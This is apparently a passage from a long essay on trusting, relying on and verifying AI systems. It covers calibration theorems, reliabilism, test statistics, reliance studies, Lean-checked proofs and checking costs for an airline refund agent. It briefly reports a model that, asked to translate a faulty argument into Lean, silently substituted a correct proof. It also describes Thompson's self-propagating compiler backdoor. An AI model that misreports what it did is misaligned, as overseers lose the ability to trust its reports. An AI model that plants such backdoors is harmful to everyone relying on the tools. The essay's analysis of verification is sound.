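A fuller version of the proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish. It uses a program Q that takes two inputs, another program P and a record of A's working. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving P, Q runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different output. Otherwise Q stops at once. An accurate A approves only programs that always stop, so Q always stops too. But if A ever approved Q, then Q, given Q and the record of that approval, would have to return an output different from its own. A therefore has no chance of approving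 Q.

### The version for calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are allowed some error. Suppose A answers "halts" in a fraction p of its runs on the same program. They call A calibrated if, whenever p is above zero, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. A matching rule applies to "does not halt". Trust now means assuming A is calibrated.

This time the program runs A on itself many times, to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If the estimate is above half, the program runs forever, and if it is below half, the program stops. The estimate is right at least 99% of the time unless p is exactly 0.5, which leaves four cases:

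| How often A answers "halts" | What the program does | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Halts at most 1% of the time | No |
| Exactly half the time | Halts at most 10% of the time, because the comparison rarely finishes | No |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | Halts at least 99% of the time | No |
| Never | Halts at least 99% of the time | It can be |

A calibrated system can therefore never answer "halts" for this program, although anyone who trusts its calibration can prove that the program halts at least 99% of the time.

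Calibration is usually measured as an average over many questions, so a well-calibrated system can still be badly wrong about one program, which is enough to disqualify it here.

### What the theorem means in practice

The main theorem has little bearing on the AI systems people use now, because they aren't accurate in its sense. It limits what a system that never fails could do, while the incoherence argument is about systems that do fail. Even a refund agent that made one false claim in a million would fall outside the theorem. Nor does the theorem show that the agent is bad to depend on, or that people should check it.

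The problem that defeats A is also very unusual. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (CSER, 2021) answers an earlier argument that used the halting problem to claim nobody could guarantee a superintelligent system's safety. No procedure can predict what every possible program will do, but engineers only need to understand the programs they write, and they can write them to be predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

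Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could fail on their examples and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that self-referring cases may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. For example, a coding agent might have to verify software that calls the same agent. They also extend the theorem to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. A perfectly accurate safety checker would have to answer "don't know" about some harmless programs, and somebody would have to decide what to do with them. For most organisations this would be a minor drawback in a checker that never made a false claim.

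The word "provably" also needs care, because a person's proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate. If the only evidence for A's accuracy is that it has passed a million tests, the conclusion is no more certain than that evidence.

The theorem also doesn't show that human minds are superior. The same argument applies to a clerk who never says anything false. Suppose a program runs forever if she says it will stop, and stops otherwise. She can't truthfully say it will stop, even though her colleagues can see that it will. Roger Penrose and John Lucas have argued from related results that people have mathematical insights no machine could have. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from that contested claim and note the objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

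### Raising trust and deserving it

The theorem defines a system's accuracy separately from people's trust in it, so a designer can change either without changing the other. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes that people may refuse to trust even a good system because they can't see its behavior or goals.

Onora O'Neill, in a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, calls more trust "a stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, and says that people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In a lecture published as Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that trustworthiness gets little attention in most public debate about trust. She suggests that audit and other forms of accountability can support trustworthiness and so help people decide when to trust and when not to.

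These two goals would lead an airline to make different changes. To raise passengers' trust ratings for its refund agent, the airline could make the agent sound warmer and tell it to stop expressing doubt. Neither change would correct a misread fare rule, and the second would make mistakes harder to notice. To make the agent deserve more trust, the airline could fix the errors, send doubtful cases to a clerk and limit what the agent can pay. The trust rating might then fall, at least at first, because passengers would hear "I'm not sure" more often.

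The incoherence argument is a good objection to raising trust in a system whose failures are frequent, unforeseeable and severe, but it doesn't apply to making the system more trustworthy. That means changing the failures until the argument's third step is no longer true. Designers can do this without eliminating chance, by making failures rarer, easier to predict or less harmful. Any of these changes may be enough for a particular task.

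People also seem to want better systems more than reassurance. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern was unreliability, including the work of checking AI's answers.

Raising trust is still a reasonable goal when people avoid a system that would serve them well. If an autonomous car crashes less often than human drivers, its maker has good reason to want nervous passengers to use it. The maker could publish the car's crash record, which would reassure people only if the record were good. A soothing voice in the cabin might reassure them just as well even if the car crashed more often.

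## Reliance: what justifies it and whether people get it right

A low crash rate is a good reason to rely on a system, but people can rely on one without any good reason, for example by planning around it after hearing only a sales pitch. An airline that hands its refunds to an AI agent should want a good reason, because it will bear the losses. Philosophers have proposed two main grounds for relying on a system that nobody fully understands: insight into how it works, and evidence that it usually gets things right.

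### Opaque systems

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. In *Grounds for trust*, a paper on computer simulations, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain opacity in terms of whether the person can access and check every step in a finite time. A programmer who knows how a processor's circuits work can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". A large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check, so it is opaque to everyone.

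Durán and Pozzi make the same point about deep neural networks, the type of program behind language models. Nobody could pause one halfway through a calculation, take in the values of all its variables and work out what it will do next. Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, because well-built software consists of modules that people can understand and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so that programmers can use a module without knowing how it works inside. Modular design would help even less with a neural network, because its internal values come from training rather than from an engineer's choices.

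### Transparency as a ground for reliance

Complete insight is unattainable, so defenders of transparency look for partial insight. Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing what an algorithm does as a whole, knowing how its code carries this out, and knowing what happened on a particular run. An airline might know in detail how its refund software passes requests to a language model but not know why the agent refused a particular passenger a refund.

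Some tools try to explain a single decision by measuring how much each input affected it. Durán and Pozzi describe one called QII, which its developers tried on a program that classifies people by income. The program put a 23-year-old man from Vietnam in the low-income group even though he had $14,000 in capital gains. In the program's data, only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in that group. QII showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most, though an observer might have suspected that his origin explained the result.

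The main objection to transparency is that the explaining tool is also a program, so people need a reason to believe it too. The tool may leave out an important part of the mechanism, and a bank might prefer a tool whose reports suit the bank. A second tool could explain the first, but people would then need a reason to believe the second. Durán and Pozzi see only two ways to end this regress. Researchers can keep going until they reach a tool simple enough for people to check themselves, which may be impractical, or they can accept some tool on faith.

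It may be easier to check an explanation by testing the agent's behaviour. If a report on the refund agent indicates that passengers' surnames have no influence, the airline can change the surnames on 1,000 old requests and see whether the decisions change. This would be a good test of the report, but belief in the explanation would then depend on evidence about behaviour, the kind of evidence that transparency was supposed to improve on.

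Durán and Pozzi also object that knowing how a system reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. They discuss a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of 95%. Learning that it used the curve of the mouth would give a judge no reason to believe its verdicts, but would give the judge a strong reason to ignore them, which the accuracy figure does not. Transparency seems to be more useful for showing that a reason to rely on a system is bad than for providing a good one.

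Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that insight into how a system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. In Shen's view, people need to be able to run the system whenever they like and see what it does. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who take their own pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually learn to trust the device. Shen allows that insight can reduce how much data people need, and that it helps when they can't say precisely what they want from a system.

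Shen's argument treats an AI system as a fixed function, which always returns the same output for the same input and random settings. An agent on a busy server doesn't quite behave like this, because rounding errors vary with the number of other users. A tester therefore has to estimate how often the agent gives each answer, which takes more runs.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek accept that such systems are opaque and propose another way to justify relying on them. Their "computational reliabilism" adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a scientist is justified in believing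 the result of a reliable simulation even if nobody can follow its steps. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already think about machine learning this way, without putting it into words.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want them to have reasons for thinking so, and list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** In this field, verification means checking that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation means comparing its results with the real world. The airline could validate its agent by running it on old requests that experienced clerks have already decided.
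- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other divided the population into a grid.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The airline could ask how the same software has worked elsewhere.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, since an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

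Robustness analysis is probably weaker evidence for language models than for simulations. It depends on the models being different enough not to all make the same mistake, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

In their later survey, Durán and Pozzi add scientific debate to the list. An AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. The debate improved the advice without anyone examining the system's inner workings.

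The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a system can be reliable in general and still be disastrously wrong in a particular case. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical AI system that usually agrees with human cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. Computational reliabilism still counts the system as reliable, and it isn't clear whether her doctors are entitled to keep using it as before. Durán and Pozzi also worry that judging a system by a few indicators that happen to be available gives each one too much influence on the verdict.

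Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, respond to the problem of rare failures by making the required standard depend on the stakes. They borrow a well-known example about a man who wants to make a deposit on a Friday, sees a long queue at his bank and decides to come back on Saturday because he remembers that the bank opens then. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, his memory seems good enough. If it would be catastrophic, he ought to check the opening hours. Similarly, a system that is right 98% of the time might be reliable enough for handling refunds but not for diagnosing cancer.

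Schmidt and Blatt also think it is a mistake to attribute reliability to the computer alone, since the user has to interpret what appears on the screen. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. An officer who doesn't know that the map covers only radiation from solid objects might wrongly conclude that a laboratory contaminated with something else is safe. A trained officer could form reliable beliefs from the same map.

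Most users can't assess all this themselves, so they need certifiers, institutions that test such systems against agreed standards. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to describe the system's main parts to certifiers, along with the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This restores a modest amount of transparency. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, similarly argues that an account of a system's reliability can't leave out its internal features.

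Computational reliabilism also leads to a regress, because the sources of reliability have to be reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the regress ends. At the refund desk, though, it ends fairly soon, because a clerk can compare a sample of decisions with the fare rules. Computational reliabilism therefore seems the better basis for deciding whether to rely on the agent, while insight into its workings is more useful for anticipating when its record will stop being a good guide.

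### What the refund agent loses without checks

The airline's own agent is a case where the evidence is easy to use. If nobody checks its decisions, the expected loss from wrong payments is:

10,000 requests × 0.02 × $150 = $30,000 a month

This averages $3 per request, including the ones the agent gets right. If the airline estimated the 2% from a careful review of 10,000 past decisions, and the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The expected loss would then be between about $26,000 and $34,000. The airline could easily underestimate this loss by counting only the mistakes that the ordinary clerk catches. The clerk catches 90% of them, so the airline would find 180 wrong payments instead of 200 and miss $3,000 of losses a month.

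### The rule of three

Some failures are bad enough that the airline can't treat them as a running cost. Suppose it wants to know how often the agent sends one passenger's records to another. It tests the agent on n requests, and this never happens. Let p be the probability of the failure on each request, and assume that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this probability to 5%:

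(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials. That is three months of requests, and having a person check them at $4 each would cost $120,000.

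If the failure rate were any higher than the bound, at least 95% of tests this long would have produced a failure. The actual rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the airline would need about 47,000 trials with no more than one failure to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that the airline would notice every failure. If the person checking catches only 90% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.9n), and 30,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of one in 9,000 instead of one in 10,000. The correction is small here but would be large for failures that people rarely notice.

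### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

The number of trials needed soon becomes impossible to run. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less excessive than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that the target had been met would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

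In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reach a similar conclusion for a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Programmers can try to do better by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini show why the returns diminish. In their data from a military-style command and control system, the testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time by the 40th failure, and could expect it to run for about 289 more before the next. By the 130th failure they had run it for 74,364 units, and could expect about 1,054 more. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the expected time to the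 next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to start by finding the faults that cause frequent failures, and the faults that remain may take a very long time to appear. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Butler and Finelli fitted a trend of this kind to six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

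Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the million years shrinks to about 16 months. An airline could replay years of old refund requests in a few days. But somebody also has to check each answer, which usually takes much longer than producing it. Fast testing therefore helps most with tasks where a computer can check the answers.

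Littlewood and Strigini think that adding other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the level of reliability people can justifiably claim, but not nearly to one failure in a billion hours. This limits computational reliabilism, since the airline may still be unable to justify an extreme claim even with more indicators. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

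Most uses of AI agents don't call for such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Testing can support modest claims about reliability, which may be all the airline needs for a system that pays refunds.

### When the conditions or the model change

A test record applies only to conditions like those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others because people use them differently. They also explain why engineers can infer less from testing software than from testing a mechanical part. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but software fails on particular combinations of events, so success on one request doesn't guarantee success on another that looks almost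 the same.

Suppose that only 300 of the airline's 30,000 clean trials were requests caused by storms. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate at one in 10,000 for the usual mixture of requests but at one in 100 for storm requests, and only the second bound is of much use during a storm.

The trials may also be less independent than they look, since a misread fare rule affects every request it covers. If the 30,000 requests involved only 100 different rules, the airline has evidence about only 100 rules. The upper bound on the chance of misreading a new rule of the same sort would then be about 3%.

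An update to the model raises a similar difficulty, because the record contains only trials of the old version. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. They think confidence in a fix can come only from running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The same caution seems reasonable for language models, because an update can change a model's answers to requests unrelated to the reason for the update.

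Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Tools that explain individual decisions are mostly ill-equipped for this, since they don't compare the old version with the new one. Developers could report on each new version, or design updates to be compatible with earlier ones, but Hatherley finds that every remedy has risks or serious limitations.

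AI agents can make the same mistake about their own evidence. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field, but the record stays in the text the agent works from. The record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the edited one. Alglave and Cousot's formal conditions for justified reliance include that the evidence is current and that the agent has the authority to act.

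An airline could apply the same idea by labelling each test result with the version of the model that produced it. Applied strictly, this would invalidate every result after the smallest change. The airline could keep some of its evidence if it knew what had changed and which decisions the change could affect, which is a good practical reason to want insight into the system. The airline could also save old requests with their correct answers. Testing a new version on them would take much less effort, because nobody would have to work out the answers again.

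### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Good evidence about a system doesn't help people who ignore it. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) recounts how John Lee and Katrina See made appropriate reliance a design goal in a 2004 paper on automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers have since tried to measure it. Over-reliance means accepting an incorrect output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. To rely appropriately, people have to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones and accept only the correct ones.

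Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, two clerks might each review a month of the refund agent's decisions, 200 of which are wrong payments. One accepts every decision, while the other catches most of the wrong payments but also overturns 3% of the correct decisions.

| | Accepts everything | Reviews each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments accepted (over-reliance) | 200 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
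| Correct decisions overturned (under-reliance) | 0 of 9,800 | 294 of 9,800 |
| Final decisions that are correct | 98.0% | 96.9% |

The clerk who never reads anything has the better accuracy score. The other clerk is better at recognising mistakes and saves the airline $27,000 in wrong payments, but loses 294 correct decisions in the process. An airline that only measured how often its staff agreed with the agent would learn almost nothing about either clerk.

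Agreement with an AI is also ambiguous because people may have reached the same answer without help. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used a sequence in which a person can decide alone, then sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Researchers can then see whether the advice changed the person's mind, and whether it did so for the better.

People can rely on AI too much or too little. Pyae cites experiments in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's numerical predictions than to another person's, and others in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than the human alternative. The effect of a recent mistake seems especially relevant to the refund desk, where a clerk who has just found an embarrassing error by the agent may spend the afternoon overturning its good decisions, although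 its error rate hasn't changed.

### Explanations, sources and stated uncertainty

Designers have tried to improve reliance by giving people more information, with mixed results. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The interventions in these studies improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

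This tally gives the same weight to small and large studies and doesn't show how big the effects were. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a given intervention will help. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, so the results may not apply to refund clerks with years of experience. Seven studies used a simulated AI system, which let researchers control its mistakes, but those mistakes may differ from a real system's.

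Explanations are an example of an intervention that can backfire. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that Pyae cites, explanations didn't consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI, and could make people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. Bussone and colleagues similarly found that fuller explanations from systems that support medical decisions could increase both trust and over-reliance. An explanation can persuade people to rely on a system without giving them the justification that transparency is supposed to provide.

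Sources should be more useful, because they give people something to check outside the system. But Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that citations aren't enough. They say users also need to be able to check whether a source supports the claim, find out why the system chose it, and challenge the answer if it's wrong. The refund agent might link to the airline's real bereavement policy and still misstate its terms. The link would help a passenger who read the policy, but it might falsely reassure one who didn't.

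Stated confidence can mislead people too, even when the number is well calibrated. Schmidt and Blatt describe a robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. A survey by Lai and colleagues found that confidence displays often affect reliance in unexpected ways. Karnatak and colleagues want systems to explain what users should do about a limitation, not just mention it. "Check whether you bought this ticket through a travel agency" would probably help a passenger more than "I am 80% confident".

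Karnatak and colleagues also think that what they call warranted reliance takes more than accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Someone might accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence, or because the interface made it look authoritative. In most experiments, both would count as appropriate reliance. But when the system makes a mistake, only the person who looked at the evidence has much chance of noticing. Their framework sets out what a system should offer its users, but it doesn't yet give researchers a way to test whether people have good reasons for their decisions as well as whether the decisions are good.

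### Whether people who trust a chatbot check it less

Researchers often used to ask people how much they trusted a system and treat the answers as a guide to how they would use it. Raees and Papangelis argue for measuring reliance separately, since people sometimes have to use a system they distrust and sometimes reject an answer from one they trust.

Pyae tested the common assumption that people who trust a system check it less. He surveyed 153 people, mostly frequent chatbot users, on how far they agreed with statements such as "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About 37% agreed that they trusted the answers, and 67% that they double-checked them. When asked what they always checked, 68% chose facts and 52% numbers, and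 only 8.5% said they rarely checked anything.

This is evidence against a strong link, but a weaker one remains possible. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may say they check more than they do. Most respondents were also students, many of them in computing or engineering, who may have learned to check their sources regardless of how much they trust them.

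The survey also compared different people at one moment, so it can't show what happens to one person over time. Everyone might check less as their trust grows, but the survey could miss this if careful people check a lot even when they trust a chatbot and careless people check little even when they don't. A study that followed the same users for several months and recorded what they actually checked would be a better test.

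The result is also hard to reconcile with accounts that define trust as reliance without monitoring. On Ferrario and colleagues' definition, someone who double-checks every answer doesn't trust the chatbot, even if she says in a survey that she does. Many of Pyae's respondents may have been wrong about their own trust, but it seems more likely that they meant something else by the word, perhaps that they expect the answers to be good and double-check out of habit.

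So asking the airline's clerks whether they trust the refund agent won't reveal how carefully they review its decisions. The airline would learn more by slipping some payments it knows are wrong into their queue and counting how many they approve.

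## Verification: checking outputs and proving properties

By slipping known mistakes into the queue, the airline could measure how many errors its clerks catch, but not whether catching them is worth what the clerks cost. Nor would it learn anything about errors that the software could rule out in advance. A clerk who compares a refund decision with the fare rules checks one output and learns little about the next. If an engineer proves that the payment software can never pay the same claim twice, that property holds for every claim the airline will ever receive. People can often check an output without understanding the system that produced it, but to prove a property they need a precise description of the system and of what it should do. Such a description is much harder to get for a language model than for payment software.

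### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in seconds, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. Mathematical proofs are similar if they are written out in enough detail. Discovering a proof can take decades, because there are endless possible next steps and most lead nowhere. To check one, a reader only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule.

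Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do this checking. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so mathematicians can let an AI system write it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, which is far more than any referee could read. The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann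 Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted this statement, which was part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves Mathlib's statement and not merely a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

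The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered with them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an unproved assumption. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted that version too, in a five-hour run.

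None of this required an opinion about Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, or much insight into the proof. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and still doesn't prove thirteen of the statements it relies on, so mathematicians know the hypothesis is true well before most of them understand why.

Checking a refund decision takes most of the work of making it, because a clerk has to open the booking and read the fare rules. The airline could make checking easier by having the agent attach the booking entry and the rule it relied on. The clerk could then confirm both quickly, but might not notice that another rule overrides the one attached. A formal proof can't have this kind of omission, because the proof checker's kernel rejects any proof with a missing step.

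### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel verifies that a proof supports a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what it should. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a Lean statement that looks like this but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well formed, though no valid proof of it could exist. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a statement that is accidentally too easy could have a valid proof.

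The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported formalising it well before anyone had a proof. Other theorems need far more preparation. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard about the Lean code could easily have assumed so.

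A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

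They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives where the closest Lean version uses five. The Lean code still proves the theorem, so this matters mainly to readers who want to build on the paper's intermediate steps. At the refund desk, the same gap would matter to passengers, because the agent might correctly refuse a claim but give a false reason, and a clerk who checked only the decision would miss the error.

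### Relying on the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions. An independent checker called nanoda did check that part, but the week-old copy used on Kumar's proof had an unrelated bug that let the proof through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had ported that part of the kernel's code.

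Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. However, De Moura's account, published two days later, describes how an OpenAI researcher used an AI specialised in security to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one it found. Since these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker would catch an error the main one missed in an ordinary proof. Still, for a result as important as the Riemann hypothesis, running one takes very little effort.

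Lean's developers also responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura introduces con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The guarantee still depends on set theory being consistent and on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. The compiler used to build con-leche could also have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, which has a different compiler.

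Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why reading a program's source code can't rule out a bad compiler. Thompson described a compiler that recognises the password-checking program and makes it accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's own source code would notice this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into each new copy of itself. After compiling this version, the attacker can delete both changes from the source code. People who inspect that code will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler.

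Thompson's argument applies to any check that uses tools. A clerk who compares refunds with the booking database, for example, relies on the database and on whatever software displays it. But checking is still useful. Faulty tools could make the certification of the Riemann proof wrong only if checkers written in different languages all wrongly accepted the same proof. That seems far less likely than a mistake somewhere in 250,000 pages that nobody had checked.

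### When a check pays for itself

Whether to check an output depends on four quantities: the error rate e, the loss L from each error, the share c of errors that the check catches, and the cost k of the check. Without a check, the expected loss per output is e × L. With one, the cost is k plus the loss from the errors it misses, which is e × L × (1 − c). The check therefore saves money when:

e × L × c > k

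At the refund desk, the left side is only $2.70 and a check costs $4, so checking everything would lose money. Suppose, however, that the agent gives each decision a confidence score, and that the least confident 20% of decisions contain 80% of the errors. The airline then has a much better option:

| Decisions checked each month | Cost of checking | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
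| None | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| All 10,000 | $40,000 | $3,000 | $43,000 |
| 2,000 at random | $8,000 | $24,600 | $32,600 |
| The 2,000 least confident | $8,000 | $8,400 | $16,400 |

The saving comes from checking the decisions the system is least confident about, since checking a random 20% costs more than checking nothing. Of the least confident decisions, 8% are wrong, so each check saves $10.80 on average. Only 0.5% of the rest are wrong, so checking one would save about 68 cents on average.

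The airline would still save money with a less reliable confidence score, as long as the flagged decisions contained more than about 30% of the errors. It could also sort requests by size, because at a 2% error rate a check pays for itself on any refund above about $222.

The rule leaves out the risk that a clerk might overturn a correct decision, and passengers' dislike of waiting. The table also leaves out the value of random checks, without which the airline wouldn't find out if the agent had started making confident mistakes. Checking a sample of 100 decisions a month would cost only $400.

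For severe failures, the rule gives a very different answer. If a leak of passenger records would cost the airline $1 million, and the agent caused one in every 10,000 requests, the expected loss would be $100 per request. Even a $50 check would be worth buying if it caught 90% of the leaks. But the airline seldom knows the rate of such rare failures well enough to do this calculation.

### Requirements, specifications and assurance cases

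Before an aircraft's control system or a nuclear shutdown system runs, engineers need good reasons to expect it to behave correctly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers get those reasons. Engineers first identify hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of harm, and change the design to remove or reduce them. They then write requirements, which describe what the system should bring about in the world, and specifications, which describe how the system will behave to achieve this.

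One requirement for the refund desk might be that every passenger who is owed a refund gets it exactly once. The matching specification might be that the payment software pays a claim if and only if the booking database lists the flight as cancelled and the payment log shows no earlier refund for that ticket. Engineers have to show that this specification would achieve the requirement, that the program follows the specification, and that anything extra in the program, such as unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

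Mathematical proof works best for showing that a program follows its specification. Whether the specification achieves the requirement depends on assumptions about the program's environment, such as that staff record every cancelled flight. Bloomfield and Rushby think identifying these assumptions is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the process.

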